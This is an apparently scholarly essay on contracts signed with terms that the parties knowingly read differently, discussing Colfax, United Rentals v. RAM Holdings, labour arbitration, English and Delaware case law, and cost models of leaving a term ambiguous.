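The two can be reconciled for some parties. The owner and the broadcaster attached different meanings to "television", but they may have attached the same meaning to their signatures, namely that both would accept whatever a tribunal decided the word meant. If so, they did not misunderstand what they were doing, and section 20 has nothing to correct. But the parties must share this understanding, and the two with leaked memos did not. Mutual knowledge is good evidence of a shared gamble, but it is not the same thing. An arbitration clause, or an email saying "let's leave that to the lawyers if it ever comes up", would be better evidence.

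### When a tribunal has no sensible basis for choosing

Even a party that accepts a tribunal's choice presumably expects the tribunal to have reasons. Posner adopted a test from William Young's 1964 *Columbia Law Review* article, under which a court should release both parties if it has "no sensible basis for choosing between conflicting understandings" of their words.

Posner got the phrase from *Oswald v. Allen*, a 1969 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Dr Oswald, a Swiss coin collector who spoke almost no English, negotiated through an interpreter to buy Mrs Allen's Swiss coins. According to Quimbee's *Oswald v. Allen*, a case brief for students, he looked at coins from two collections without realising that they were separate. Pollack (1968) records in the trial court's opinion, *Oswald v. Allen*, that he claimed every Swiss coin she owned for $50,000, and that she answered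 that there had been no meeting of minds. Posner counted the case among those in which neither party was to blame.

Colfax's dispute was easier. Judge Cudahy, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the summary listed only changes and had no entry for a four-colour 78-inch press. The natural inference was that nothing had changed for that press. Also, a larger press usually needs a larger crew. If three men can run a 60-inch press, it is reasonable to infer that three can run a smaller one, but not a larger one. These are ordinary reasons for preferring one reading, and they don't depend on who was at fault.

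Posner blurred this distinction when he wrote that if neither party deserves more of the blame, there is no "nonarbitrary basis" for deciding whose understanding to enforce. He inferred from equal fault that there is no contract, the same inference that weakens the official explanation of section 20. Young's wording avoids this mistake because it covers any sensible basis for deciding. It also answers Palmer's complaint that the Restatement ignored how clear the words were.

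This suggests a better rule for the film licence than either "no agreement" or "the tribunal must choose". If people in the trade nearly always use "television" to exclude streaming, or the owner's earlier licences listed streaming as a separate right, the court has a reason to choose the owner's reading, and the broadcaster took that risk. If usage is evenly split and no other evidence favours either reading, the court should undo the licence. Neither side would be escaping a lost bet, because the bet was never settled, and two people who bet on a race likewise get their stakes back if nobody runs it.

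An arbitrator is freer than a judge to choose between the parties' meanings on weak grounds, because courts hardly ever overturn an award. Posner described the right of review as "excruciatingly limited". Parties who care much more about getting an answer than about the grounds for it would therefore do better with an arbitrator.

### Can an arbitrator find that there was no contract?

Posner gave a second reason for sending Colfax to arbitration. Even if the two sides had never agreed about crew sizes, they had agreed to arbitrate disputes about any agreement that Colfax signed. The Supreme Court had held in *Prima Paint* that a party can't escape an arbitration clause merely by challenging the contract that contains it. Colfax could therefore ask the arbitrator to rescind the agreement on the ground that there had been no meeting of minds.

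The third judge on the panel, McDade, agreed that Colfax had taken a risk and had to face the consequences, but he thought the court's position was inconsistent. He took "meeting of the minds" literally, as a requirement for any contract to exist. Because the court had already found that a contract existed, he thought the arbitrator should interpret it and not reconsider whether it existed. On his view, an arbitrator who found no meeting of the minds would also be finding that she had no authority to decide anything.

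Cudahy avoided the problem by treating "no meeting of minds" as a metaphor. He explained that a court that finds no meeting of minds means that it cannot find a non-arbitrary way to choose between two readings. It then lets the parties undo the contract and return what they have received, much as it would after a mutual mistake. On this view a contract did exist, so the arbitrator can end it without denying her own authority. Cudahy added in a footnote that he thought an arbitrator was very unlikely to do this, since arbitrators have little wish to end labour contracts.

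Cudahy's account fits better with Posner's argument, because if a gamble can end in "no sensible basis", someone must have the power to call it off. Posner's second reason also makes McDade's puzzle less serious than it looks. If the arbitrator's authority comes from the agreement to arbitrate, it can survive a finding that the parties never agreed about presses. That leaves McDade's narrower complaint that the arbitrator could reverse a finding the court had already made. Posner replied that he did not mean to bind her.

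McDade also called the majority's approach "rather novel, but realistic". He said that the appeal court, having found the line ambiguous, would traditionally have sent the case back for evidence on whether the parties had formed a contract. For the owner and the broadcaster, that evidence would include the conversation in which each rejected the other's reading.

### Unions and employers who leave wording to an arbitrator

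Posner's approach was less novel in labour relations. Shulman (1955), in *Reason, Contract, and Law in Labor Relations*, described how negotiators for a large company and its union run out of time and come under "almost irresistible pressure to find a verbal formula" that both can accept, even though it may mean different things to them. One side may notice an ambiguity and say nothing, because raising it could wreck the deal or produce a clearer clause that suits it less. Shulman, then dean of Yale Law School, was also a standing arbitrator. He had decided claims ranging from fifteen minutes' pay for one worker to a paid lunch period for more than sixty thousand workers, which cost $7–8 million a year.

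Shulman's negotiators mostly suspect a disagreement and avoid confirming it. Archibald Cox of Harvard described the full case in 1959. Employers and unions, he wrote, often sign although each knows that the other gives the words a different meaning. All they share is a wish to put the question off and, if someone has to settle it, to "take a gamble upon an arbitrator's ruling". Peters (1961), in *Posner v. Grunwald-Marx, Inc*, quoted this passage for the California Supreme Court and thought it sound. (The Posner in that title was a union official.)

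In the dispute before Peters, a clothing company had moved its plants from Los Angeles to Phoenix the day before a paid holiday and terminated its workers, and the union wanted holiday and vacation pay. The agreement did not mention a move, so the contract was incomplete and the dispute did not involve two known readings. The approval of Cox's remark therefore shows how judges thought about labour agreements in general and is not a ruling on deliberate ambiguity. Peters also relied on three 1960 decisions in which the Supreme Court told courts to leave questions of meaning to the arbitrator because it was the arbitrator's judgment "that was bargained for", a reason very close to Posner's third premise.

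Shulman also gives an example of parties who sign although neither would accept the other's terms in writing. Many companies have old practices that the agreement does not mention, such as a paid rest period or a Christmas bonus. He guesses that many agreements would never be signed if the union insisted on a clause preserving all such practices, or the employer on a clause letting it change any of them. Both sides sign without either clause, and an arbitrator later has to decide whether the employer can stop the bonus. Parties can evidently refuse each other's wording and still accept an arbitrator's decision, at least where both expect to use one.

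A refusal to decide would not leave the two sides equal either. Most grievances are complaints about something the employer has done or refused to do, so the employer's view prevails in a stalemate. Suppose the agreement does not say whether overtime is compulsory, and the company disciplines a worker for refusing it. If the arbitrator declines to rule, the discipline stands. Similarly, in the film licence example from the last section, concluding that there was "no agreement about streaming" gives the owner what she wanted.

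It would be rash to apply all of this to commercial contracts. Cox's explanation depended on features of the workplace: an agreement has to cover thousands of people and situations for years, ordinary workers have to be able to read it, and the company and its employees must eventually reach some bargain. The film's owner, by contrast, can license it to someone else. Shulman also did not trust judges with this work, because he expected them to lay down general principles whether or not these matched what the particular parties had in mind. *The Integrity of the Arbitral Process*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, reports that he wanted the law to "stay out". Cox expected the courts to learn what was special about arbitration and to limit their own role.

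### Compromise drafting in English law

English judges interpret badly agreed wording in commercial contracts without asking whether the parties understood it the same way. The leading recent example is the UK Supreme Court's *Wood v Capita Insurance Services Ltd* (2017). Capita had bought an insurance broker, and the sellers had promised to cover certain losses "arising out of claims or complaints registered with" the financial regulator. After the sale, a review showed that the broker's staff had misled customers. The broker had to report this to the regulator and agreed to compensate the customers. Capita wanted the main seller to pay, but he replied that no customer had made a claim or complaint.

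The trial judge sided with Capita, but the Court of Appeal preferred the seller's reading. The Supreme Court called the clause's meaning "avoidably opaque" and also chose the seller's reading. Lord Hodge, who gave the judgment, warned that a clause may be a negotiated compromise, or the most precise wording the negotiators could agree on. He observed that even professionally drafted contracts contain unclear provisions because the parties have conflicting aims or a deadline forces them to settle. He treated these as reasons to read the text carefully and to consider its background and similar clauses elsewhere.

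This supports the idea that a contract can survive a failure to agree on clear words. It is weaker evidence about parties who know each other's readings, since the court did not find that Capita and the sellers had told each other theirs before signing. That knowledge is also hard to show when an English court interprets a contract because, as the UK Supreme Court repeated, the background the court may consider excludes evidence of the prior negotiations. If the owner and the broadcaster had chosen English law, the judge would normally read "television" without considering the conversation in which each told the other what it meant by the word. The judge would interpret their licence like any other unclear contract, and one of them would probably win.

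### Decisions since Colfax

Both sides cited Colfax in *AM Castle & Co. v. United Steelworkers of America* (1995), a case in the Northern District of Illinois. A union wanted to arbitrate a dispute over a company's retirement savings plan. The company argued that both sides had misunderstood the plan, so there was no contract to arbitrate. The union could point to Colfax's rule about accepted risk, and the company to the exception for ambiguities that neither side could see.

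The label for that exception, "latent" ambiguity, has caused some confusion. Posner called an ambiguity latent when neither party knew of it. *Confold Pacific v. Polaris Industries*, a later case from the same appeals court, uses the word in its more usual sense, where a contract looks clear to an outsider but is ambiguous to someone who knows the commercial background. "Television rights" could be latent in the usual sense, because a judge might see nothing wrong with it on paper, but not in Posner's, because the owner and the broadcaster both knew about the problem. His argument depends on what the parties could see, so it implies that a tribunal should interpret the film licence.

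Courts continue to interpret terms that have two reasonable readings. In *Lexington Insurance Co. v. RLI Insurance Co.* (2020), insurers disagreed about whether certain payments by their customer counted towards the point at which the next insurer had to pay. The Seventh Circuit found the custom-made term ambiguous and used undisputed evidence of the negotiations to decide what it meant.

Cook (2026), in *Kentucky Downs Management, Inc. v. Kentucky Downs, LLC*, did much the same in Delaware. The buyers of a racetrack could keep $10 million of the price if a pending lawsuit ended in a "final non-appealable unfavorable ruling". Kentucky's highest court then declared the track's betting machines illegal, but the legislature changed the law before the buyers lost any money. The sellers said a ruling that cost the buyers nothing was not "unfavorable". An earlier judge had found both readings reasonable.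 After a trial, Cook ruled for the buyers because the original agreement had tied the payment to actual losses and the parties had later removed that requirement.

The amendment gave Cook the kind of sensible basis that Young's test requires. Evidence of negotiations may be less useful when the ambiguity is deliberate. If the owner and the broadcaster had struck out the words "excluding streaming", a court might see a concession by the owner. But if their emails show each side stating its own reading and neither giving way, the emails prove that they disagreed but don't show which side should win.

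## When one side speaks and the other keeps silent

The owner and the broadcaster both stated their readings and still held to them when they signed. In a long negotiation, one side may state its position early and then stop repeating it. In *United Rentals, Inc. v. RAM Holdings, Inc.*, Chandler (2007) had to decide whether United Rentals could force a buyer to complete a merger worth about $7 billion. In early July 2007, each side's lawyer knew what the other wanted. By the time they signed on 22 July, only the buyer's lawyers were still pressing their view, and Chandler held United Rentals to it.

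The buyer was the private equity firm Cerberus, acting through two shell companies with almost no assets. It agreed to pay $34.50 a share, but on 14 November it wrote that it would not go ahead on those terms and offered either to renegotiate or to pay a $100 million fee. United Rentals' shares fell by more than 30 percent that day. Cerberus admitted breaking the agreement and did not rely on the material adverse change clause, which would have let it out if the seller's business had seriously worsened. The parties disputed only the remedy. United Rentals wanted specific performance, a court order to close the deal, while Cerberus said it owed only the $100 million.

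### Two clauses that did not fit together

Section 9.10 let United Rentals seek an order forcing the buyer to close if the buyer had financing available but refused to draw on it. The section's last sentence made all of it "subject in all respects" to section 8.2(e), which capped the buyer's liability at $100 million and provided that "in no event shall the Company seek equitable relief", or any money damages "in excess of such amount". Equitable relief means court orders such as injunctions and specific performance, as opposed to damages.

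United Rentals argued that "in excess of such amount" limited both halves of the ban, so the ban covered only equitable remedies that involve paying money. It also argued that the fee was the exclusive remedy only if someone had formally terminated the agreement, which nobody had done. Finally, it argued that on the buyer's reading, section 9.10 contained a detailed right that the seller could never use.

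Cerberus answered that "subject to" made section 8.2(e) override section 9.10, and that the phrase about excess amounts grammatically applied only to money damages. It added that nobody can specifically enforce an agreement that has ended, so if section 8.2(e) mattered only after termination, there would have been no reason to make section 9.10 subject to it.

### From a "broken record" to "I get it"

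Eric Swedenburg, the seller's lawyer, sent the first draft on 18 May. It let the seller, United Rentals, force a closing and enforce the letter in which the buyer's backers promised their share of the money. Swedenburg acknowledged that sellers in private equity buyouts did not usually get this much. On 18 June the buyer's lawyer, Peter Ehrenberg, struck out these provisions and wrote in capitals that his client would not agree to a guarantee. Over the next weeks each lawyer largely reversed the other's changes, which Swedenburg later described as a "broken record on both sides".

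On 12 July the two teams met at the offices of UBS, the seller's bank. Ehrenberg and a Cerberus executive, Steven Mayer, testified that the seller's team agreed there to accept a fee as its only remedy. The seller's witnesses denied it. Ehrenberg could not find his notes of the meeting, and Swedenburg's notes recorded no such agreement.

Ehrenberg's next draft, of 15 July, contained the ban on equitable relief and a new sentence making section 9.10 subject to it. In June he had deleted the seller's right to force a closing. This time he left most of that right in place and relied on the new sentence to cancel it. He conceded at trial that deleting it might have been clearer. On 16 July Swedenburg told him that the seller was "okay with" these provisions as written. Neither mentioned specific performance.

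Two days later Swedenburg struck out the words "equitable relief". At trial he accepted that they included specific performance and that this was "probably why" he had removed them. But on 19 July he told Ehrenberg that his changes to the section were "technical and non-substantive". A colleague of Ehrenberg's told Swedenburg that the words had to go back in because the fee was supposed to be the seller's only remedy, and recalled that he answered "I get it". Swedenburg recalled saying "Okay. That's fine." Earlier that day he had been asking for a fee large enough to make walking away "painful" for the buyer, which suggests he was at least worried that the buyer could walk away.

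Another warning came when Mayer told the seller's bankers that he viewed the deal as an "option", meaning that Cerberus could pay the fee and leave. (The opinion dates this conversation to both 19 and 21 July.) One of the bankers, Cary Kochman, said that this was crazy and a nonstarter. Mayer backed off and said he was fully committed to the transaction. The bankers reported the exchange to Gary Horowitz, the partner supervising Swedenburg. Horowitz then spoke to Ehrenberg but, by his own account, did not mention Mayer's view or say whether he agreed with it.

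### The forthright negotiator principle

Chandler first considered the text alone and found both readings reasonable, though he called the question "exceedingly close", so he could not decide the case without a trial. He then heard seven witnesses over two days and searched the extrinsic evidence (drafts, notes and testimony from outside the text) for a meaning the parties had shared. He found none, and called the negotiation "deeply flawed". Both lawyers and one of the bankers testified that they could not remember anyone using the words "specific performance".

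Delaware follows the objective theory of contract, but under the forthright negotiator principle, a party's private belief about a term counts if the other side knew or should have known of it. Courts turn to this principle when the other evidence gives no obvious answer.

Chandler applied it to each side. He found that even if United Rentals believed it could force a closing, nothing it said late in the negotiation gave the buyer reason to know this. Cerberus did believe that it could pay and leave. Its chief executive told the court that he did not really know what "specific performance" meant, but he was sure that nobody could make him close. United Rentals knew or should have known of this belief from the drafts, the talk on 19 July and Mayer's remark about an option. If it disagreed, Chandler wrote, it had "an affirmative duty to clarify its position". The agreement therefore had the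 buyer's meaning, which is also the result under section 201(2) of the Restatement when only one side has reason to know of a difference.

### How knowledge of a disagreement goes stale

The buyer certainly knew in early July that United Rentals wanted the power to force a closing. Chandler did not treat that as knowledge of how United Rentals read the final text, and he was right not to, because a party can want something from a contract without thinking the contract gives it. Once Ehrenberg added words that appeared to remove that power, and Swedenburg accepted them, the buyer could reasonably suppose that United Rentals had given way. United Rentals had no similar reason to think that the buyer had changed its mind, since the buyer's lawyers kept returning to the point.

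The same thing could happen with the film licence. Suppose the broadcaster argues for streaming in March, then emails in June that it is "fine with the rights clause", and both sign in July. The owner may well conclude that the broadcaster has dropped the claim. If the broadcaster privately still thinks "television" includes streaming, and knows that she doesn't, a Delaware court could hold it to her reading. Parties who want to sign despite a known disagreement have to make sure that both still know about it when they sign.

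Swedenburg's description of his changes was especially damaging. Striking "equitable relief" could have signaled that the seller still expected to force a closing, but calling the change technical greatly weakened that signal, and letting the words return eliminated it.

The finding that the buyer had no reason to know the seller's reading is open to doubt, though, because of a conversation shortly before signing. Kochman, the seller's banker, told Mayer, a senior Cerberus executive, that the deal was not an option and that he would never take one to the seller's board. Chandler used this conversation mainly to show that United Rentals had been warned, but it seems at least as good as evidence that Cerberus had been warned too. The best defense of the finding is that Kochman objected to the idea of an option without claiming that the contract let his client force a closing. Mayer's reply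 was about what Cerberus intended to do, and he testified that having a right to walk away did not mean planning to use it. The seller then signed with the disputed words unchanged. Cerberus could have inferred that Kochman was objecting to its level of commitment and not to the wording, but a judge could reasonably have found that both sides had reason to know each other's reading.

### What the burden of proof added

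United Rentals was asking for an order of specific performance, so it had to prove its case. Chandler first required it to show that, more likely than not, the parties' common understanding allowed specific performance. It failed to show this, so it did not reach the second stage, where it would have had to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it deserved the order.

Chandler therefore probably did not need to find that United Rentals should have known what the buyer meant. The seller had nothing to enforce once it could not show that the parties shared a meaning or that the buyer had reason to know the seller's meaning. If Cerberus had instead sued for a declaration that the fee was the only remedy, it would presumably have had to prove its reading. It would have succeeded on Chandler's findings, so the burden did not change the result here.

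It would matter much more if Kochman's protest had put the buyer on notice. Both sides would then have had reason to know of the difference, and section 20 of the Restatement would point to no agreement. A judge who followed Chandler's approach to the burden could reject the seller's claim and leave the rest of the contract alone. Who has to sue therefore matters to the owner and the broadcaster. An owner who sues to stop the streaming may have to prove that both sides understood the licence to exclude it, while a broadcaster that seeks a declaration before it starts streaming may have to prove the opposite.

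### If the seller had repeated its reading

Suppose Swedenburg had written to Ehrenberg on 21 July that United Rentals read the agreement as allowing it to force a closing whenever the financing was available. Suppose Ehrenberg had replied that the company could not, and that the fee was its only remedy, and they had signed the next day without changing a word. Each side would have known the other's reading, and the ambiguity would have been deliberate.

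The forthright negotiator principle does not resolve this dispute, because both negotiators have been forthright. One version of it, which Chandler quotes from a 1996 Delaware case, *U.S. West v. Time Warner*, allows a court to enforce a reasonable reading that one side holds and the other knows about. Both readings meet that test here, so this version would support both sides. Section 201(2) avoids the contradiction because it favours neither side when both know that their meanings differ.

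Under section 20, the parties would have no agreement if the difference was material. It plainly was, because one reading required the buyer to complete a $7 billion transaction and the other let it leave for $100 million. If the whole merger agreement failed, United Rentals would also lose its contractual claim to the fee. That would leave it worse off than it actually was, since Duhl reports that it took the $100 million and did not appeal. A court might instead cut out only the disputed provisions and ask whether its general powers allowed it to order a closing. United Rentals would have a respectable argument that damages capped at $100 million were not an adequate substitute.

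On Posner's view in *Colfax*, the contract would stand and the court would have to choose between the readings if it had a sensible basis. The buyer would probably still win, because "subject to" is a normal way of ranking clauses and Chandler thought the buyer's grammatical reading of the ban was at least as reasonable as the seller's. United Rentals could reply that its letter of 21 July showed it had not given up the right when it let "equitable relief" back in. If the arguments were balanced, Posner's approach would release both parties. Under Chandler's burden of proof, the seller's claim would instead fail but the contract would survive, with the fee still payable.

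The letter would have been most useful before signing, when Cerberus could still have accepted the seller's reading, insisted on clearer words or withdrawn. It might well have withdrawn, since Ehrenberg testified that Mayer had said on 12 July that Cerberus would not proceed unless it could discharge its obligation by paying a fee.

### Later Delaware cases

Delaware judges had stated the principle before 2007, including in *Comrie v. Enterasys Networks* (2003), but Duhl credits Chandler's decision with bringing it into merger lawyers' everyday vocabulary. The decision remains an authority on who has to prove what. In the 2026 dispute over the Kentucky Downs racetrack, Cook relied on it to require the sellers to show that their reading of "unfavorable ruling" was the common understanding. He also quoted a 1995 decision under which a party that wants to enforce its reading of ambiguous words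 must show that the other side knew, or had reason to know, of that reading. That rule is very close to the forthright negotiator principle, with the burden on the party suing.

The Kentucky Downs sellers would have had great difficulty showing what the buyers knew, even without the amendment that decided the case against them. The trial record contained only 19 exhibits, four of them deposition transcripts. When both sides asked for judgment without a trial in 2023, neither attached any communication from the negotiations about the disputed clause.

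Parties can also agree to keep such evidence out. In *Texas Pacific Land Corp. v. Horizon Kinetics LLC* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery enforced a clause that barred it from giving weight to the contract's drafting history. A group of investors had promised to vote their shares as the company's board recommended, except on matters "related to" a merger or other extraordinary transaction. The company wanted approval to create more shares, mainly to pay for acquisitions. The judge found both sides' readings of "related to" reasonable, at least as applied to mergers and acquisitions, but did not use the drafts to choose between them. He could still consider trade usage and how the parties had behaved after signing. The company won, and Texas Pacific Land Corporation's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Ruling in Favor of Texas* (2024) reported that the judgment had survived an appeal.

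If the merger agreement had contained a similar clause, much of the evidence against United Rentals might have been useless to Cerberus, including the words "I get it" and the history of the phrase "equitable relief". According to the Texas Pacific ruling, parties might want such a clause because litigation over drafting history is expensive, and excluding that history may make the result more predictable. The judge also thought that a limit on evidence is more likely to be efficient when the parties agree to it before any dispute, because neither yet knows whom it will hurt.

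The attraction for the owner and the broadcaster would be that neither could later use a careless email to prove that the other had conceded. But neither could easily prove that they had openly disagreed, so a court would probably treat "television" as an ordinary ambiguous word and look to trade usage, much as an English court would.

### Should lawyers leave a known inconsistency in place?

The lawyers on both sides approved the merger agreement although, according to Duhl, they were well aware that its provisions appeared to conflict. He thinks they should not have approved it, because he believes a lawyer owes the client clear drafting and is ethically obliged to reveal inconsistencies she knows about and not to add to them. He is writing about lawyers whose clients have at least as much bargaining power as the other side, not about consumers who have to accept a standard form.

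Duhl's practical argument is that ambiguous drafting can defeat what the parties actually consented to. Some courts decide whether a contract is ambiguous from the text alone. Chandler thought the question exceedingly close, and if he had found the contract unambiguous, United Rentals could have won its reading without a trial. Cerberus would have had to close a deal that it believed it could leave, and nobody would have examined what its lawyers had told Swedenburg. Duhl also objects that parties who use ambiguity to reach a deal leave the courts to make an imprecise judgment afterwards.

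The opinion only partly supports Duhl's reading that Chandler rejected conscious ambiguity and told lawyers to draft clearly. Chandler criticised the drafting and held it against United Rentals that the company had not clarified its position. But he also wrote that contract law does not require "optimally clear language" and that parties often accept some ambiguity to reach a compromise, citing Posner. The duty he described applies to a party that wants its own reading to prevail, so it doesn't follow that a lawyer who leaves the ambiguity in place has behaved unethically.

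John Coates, a professor who wrote an expert report for the case, also defended the drafting technique, pointing out that many people have to approve the marked-up changes to a merger agreement. If a lawyer adds one sentence containing "subject to", reviewers can see the effect by reading that sentence. If the lawyer rewrites every clause that it affects, they have many more pages to check. This is a good reason for using overriding clauses in general, but a weak excuse for section 9.10. Ehrenberg was already editing the seller's right to force a closing, and in June he had deleted it. Deleting it again would have given reviewers very little extra to read.

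One could go further and deny that there was any inconsistency to reveal, because "subject to" ranks two provisions, so a reader who finds a conflict knows which one governs. Cerberus made this argument, relying on earlier Delaware decisions. It would be convincing if section 8.2(e) had clearly banned specific performance, but the parties disagreed about whether it did, and ranking the clauses could not settle what the higher one prohibited. A lawyer may honestly believe that her wording is clear, but Duhl's objection is to ambiguity that the lawyer knows about.

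The most natural defence of deliberate ambiguity is that neither side deceives the other. If the owner and the broadcaster have each said what "television" means to them, their lawyers have nothing left to disclose. This defence is harder to make for Swedenburg, who called a change technical although he apparently saw that it protected a right his client cared about. Duhl could still complain that the film lawyers are contributing to an ambiguity. But if each has explained the risk to her client, and the client would rather sign than keep arguing, it is hard to see whom she has wronged, except perhaps the court that has to interpret the contract.

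That defence covers only people who know the meanings differ, and a public company's shareholders do not take part in the negotiations. An early draft of United Rentals' proxy statement, the document that describes a merger to shareholders before they vote, left out any right to specific performance. Chandler accepted that the final version may have fitted the seller's reading. Shareholders who relied on that version could have believed that their company could force a closing, without learning that the buyer's lawyers had said it could not.

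## Why parties sign a term they know they read differently

A client who would rather sign than keep arguing about an ambiguous term is weighing the cost of settling it now against the cost of a possible dispute later. A decade after deciding *Colfax*, Posner (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation*, combined the two in a formula for what a contract costs society:

x + p(x)[y + z + e(x, y, z)]

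Here x is the cost of negotiating and drafting the contract, and p is the chance of litigation, which falls as the parties spend more on clarity. If they go to court, y is what they spend on the case, z is what it costs the court system, and e is the cost of judges' mistakes. Another dollar spent on drafting is worthwhile if it saves more than a dollar in expected dispute costs. Taxpayers cover much of z, so the parties have less reason to be clear than would be best for society.

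Agreeing whether to exclude streaming is expensive for the owner and the broadcaster, even though writing "excluding streaming" would cost them almost nothing. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, points out that negotiating precise terms also causes delay, during which a deal may collapse or confidential information may leak. Suppose the licence would make the two parties $3 million better off in total than their next best options. If insisting on an answer about streaming carries a 5 percent risk of losing the deal, that risk alone costs them an expected $150,000.

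### When leaving the term open looks cheaper

The condition below is a simplified illustration of this trade-off, not Posner's own formula. Leaving the term open looks better to the parties jointly when

N + q[(p1 + p2 − 1)V − C] > 0

N is the cost of settling the term now, q is the chance that the term ever matters, V is the value of the streaming rights, and C is what both sides together would spend on litigation. The owner puts her chance of winning at p1, and the broadcaster puts its own at p2.

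If the parties settle the question now, they pay N, and one of them gets the streaming rights, worth V. If they leave it open and it comes up later, the owner expects to get p1 × V from a court, the broadcaster expects p2 × V, and together they spend C. Their combined expected gain over having settled it is (p1 + p2 − 1)V − C, not counting N. Multiplying this by q and adding the N they saved gives the condition. It assumes that the rights are worth the same to both parties and that they always litigate if the question comes up.

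With V = $10 million, C = $2 million and N = $150,000, the apparent gain or loss from leaving the term open is:

| Chance that streaming ever matters | Each side expects a 40% chance of winning | The estimates sum to 1 | Each side expects a 60% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$50,000 | +$50,000 | +$150,000 |
| 10% | −$250,000 | −$50,000 | +$150,000 |

In the middle column, the two sides agree about the odds, whether both think the case is even or both think the owner would win 70 percent of the time. They only have to compare N with the expected cost of litigation. A 5 percent chance of spending $2 million has an expected cost of $100,000, so they should leave the term open. At 10 percent, the expected cost is $200,000, so they should settle the term. The break-even point is 7.5 percent.

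The value of the streaming rights makes no difference in this column because, when the two sides agree about the odds, a trial only decides which of them gets the rights, and their combined expectation is always V. In practice the value does matter, because people spend more on lawyers when more is at stake, and a party that couldn't survive losing would pay extra to avoid the gamble. The condition also leaves out the risk that a court following section 20 will find no contract, in which case a dispute about streaming could undo the cable deal as well.

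### Why shared optimism is misleading

If each side expects to win 60 percent of the time, together they expect to receive $12 million from rights worth $10 million. The extra $2 million cancels out the $2 million they would spend on litigation, so leaving the term open seems to save them the full $150,000, even if they were certain to end up in court. But only one of them can win, so with a 10 percent chance of going to court they lose $50,000 on average, as in the middle column.

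Much less optimism would be enough to change their decision. At 10 percent, the estimates only have to sum to slightly more than 1.05, so the parties would leave the term open if each put its own chances at 53 percent.

One or both sides may be wrong. If the owner does have a 60 percent chance, only the broadcaster is wrong, and it has overvalued its position by $200,000. If the chances are even, each side has overvalued its position by $100,000.

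Parties who know each other's readings can still make this mistake, because knowing how the other side reads a term doesn't tell them how confident it is. The broadcaster may think the owner is bluffing. They could compare estimates, but a party that admitted to a 40 percent chance would weaken its bargaining position.

Still, part of what optimistic parties gain is real. If arguing about streaming would have stopped them from agreeing the licence, they have saved a deal worth $3 million to them.

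### Each side does its own sums

Contract theorists often assume that both sides choose wording together to keep their combined costs low. Thomas objects that in most negotiations each side puts its own interests first and hides information from the other. Unclear wording may also suit one side better in a dispute.

Suppose the chance of a dispute is 10 percent, each party would pay half the cost of settling the term now, and settling it would give each as much as it could expect from a court. The broadcaster has its own litigation department, so it would spend only $400,000 on the case, while the owner would spend $1.6 million. Leaving the term open then saves the broadcaster $35,000 and costs the owner $85,000. If the owner paid the broadcaster $50,000 to settle the term, both would be better off. But proposing this would reveal how much she fears a lawsuit, and the broadcaster might ask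 for more.

Thomas also argues that nobody can do the calculation reliably. The parties would have to estimate the chance of a dispute, the chance that it reaches court, the cost of each stage, the chance of a judicial error and the date of every loss. Thomas classes the costs of future disputes as what the economist Frank Knight called "unmeasurable uncertainty", as distinct from "measurable risk".

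The film example supports this. The right decision changes when the chance of a dispute is somewhere between 5 and 10 percent, and a lawyer probably couldn't say with confidence which figure is closer to the actual chance. Timing also matters. If the dispute would come five years after signing and the parties discount future costs at 8 percent a year, the $2 million is worth about $1.36 million today. At a 10 percent chance, leaving the term open then saves about $14,000 instead of losing $50,000.

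Thomas concludes that it is irrational even to try the full calculation, and proposes a decision tree for choosing between vague and precise wording that uses a few key pieces of information and ignores the rest. Thomas tries it on hypothetical clauses about compensation, termination and indemnification (a promise to cover the other side's losses), and finds that it picks efficient wording faster and more consistently than a cost–benefit analysis. Because the clauses are hypothetical, the test doesn't show whether people who used the tree would have fewer or cheaper disputes. The tree is also less useful to the owner and the broadcaster, who have two fairly precise meanings to choose from and can't agree on either. But they could use a similar rule of thumb, such as settling the point if the broadcaster already has plans to stream films during the licence.

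### Lawyers, managers and departments

Little evidence shows that drafters weigh these costs in practice. Thomas looked at some of the most common contract-drafting textbooks and found none that advises parties to balance present costs against future ones. Many recommend precision in all cases. Posner himself remarked that many contract lawyers seem to give little thought to possible litigation.

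Claire Hill, a contracts scholar whom Thomas quotes, doubts that parties to complex business deals leave gaps to save money. In her experience, negotiators don't seem to spare any expense, and they resolve every open point that someone has identified. If she is right, deliberate ambiguity should be rare in such deals, because the parties would resolve any disagreement they knew about. The United Rentals merger is at least a partial counterexample, since the lawyers negotiated the seller's remedies for two months and the parties still signed conflicting clauses.

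Parties may sign such a term because the people who negotiate the contract don't bear the losses from a later dispute. A manager whose bonus depends on closing a deal by December loses a lot from a delay but may work somewhere else by the time anyone sues. Such a manager counts all of N in the condition and hardly any of C. Duhl blames lawyers for inconsistent clauses, but Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai respond that the lawyers may be following instructions, since experienced clients often tell them to compromise and close unless there is a major disagreement over a material term. Thomas also doubts that lawyers fail to do cost–benefit analysis mainly because they neglect their clients' interests, since even a conscientious lawyer couldn't do it properly.

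Companies also have to negotiate internally. *Collaborative Intent* (Hwang 2022) draws on two dozen interviews with people who put deals together inside companies, in industries from technology to hospitality and gaming. All of them said they had to win support from groups within the company that had different aims. Hwang argues that vague or missing terms may be by-products of this process, and not necessarily choices anyone made for good reasons.

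This could happen with the film licence. Suppose the broadcaster's streaming division will approve the deal only if it includes streaming, and its finance department only if the fee stays the same. The owner wants a higher fee for streaming. No clear wording satisfies everyone, but "television rights" at the existing fee may get both approvals. The broadcaster's negotiator knows how the owner reads the term, but the head of streaming may not, so she may well be telling the truth if she later testifies that she had never heard of the owner's reading.

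Hwang offers this theory in addition to the usual explanations, such as saving costs and relying on reputation. The interviews make the broadcaster story plausible, but they concern vague and incomplete contracts in general and do not show how often companies knowingly sign a term that the other side reads differently.

### Avoiding bad news and preserving trust

A party may also avoid a subject because raising it would reveal something. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, modelled a contract between a principal and an agent who have different information. She proved that if drafting or enforcing terms costs something, this difference makes the contract less complete than it would be if both knew everything. Leaving a term out can signal to the agent what kind of principal it is dealing with. For example, a broadcaster that asks for a clause on its own bankruptcy may make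 the owner wonder about its finances. A healthy broadcaster therefore has a reason to leave the clause out, as does a struggling one that wants to look healthy.

This explains silence better than it explains deliberate ambiguity. It fits the two parties with leaked memos quite well, because neither could raise the point without revealing what it knew. The parties in the original example may still want to hide how much they care. If the broadcaster refused to sign without streaming, the owner might guess that it was about to launch a big streaming service and ask for a higher fee. The broadcaster keeps its plans to itself by dropping the subject.

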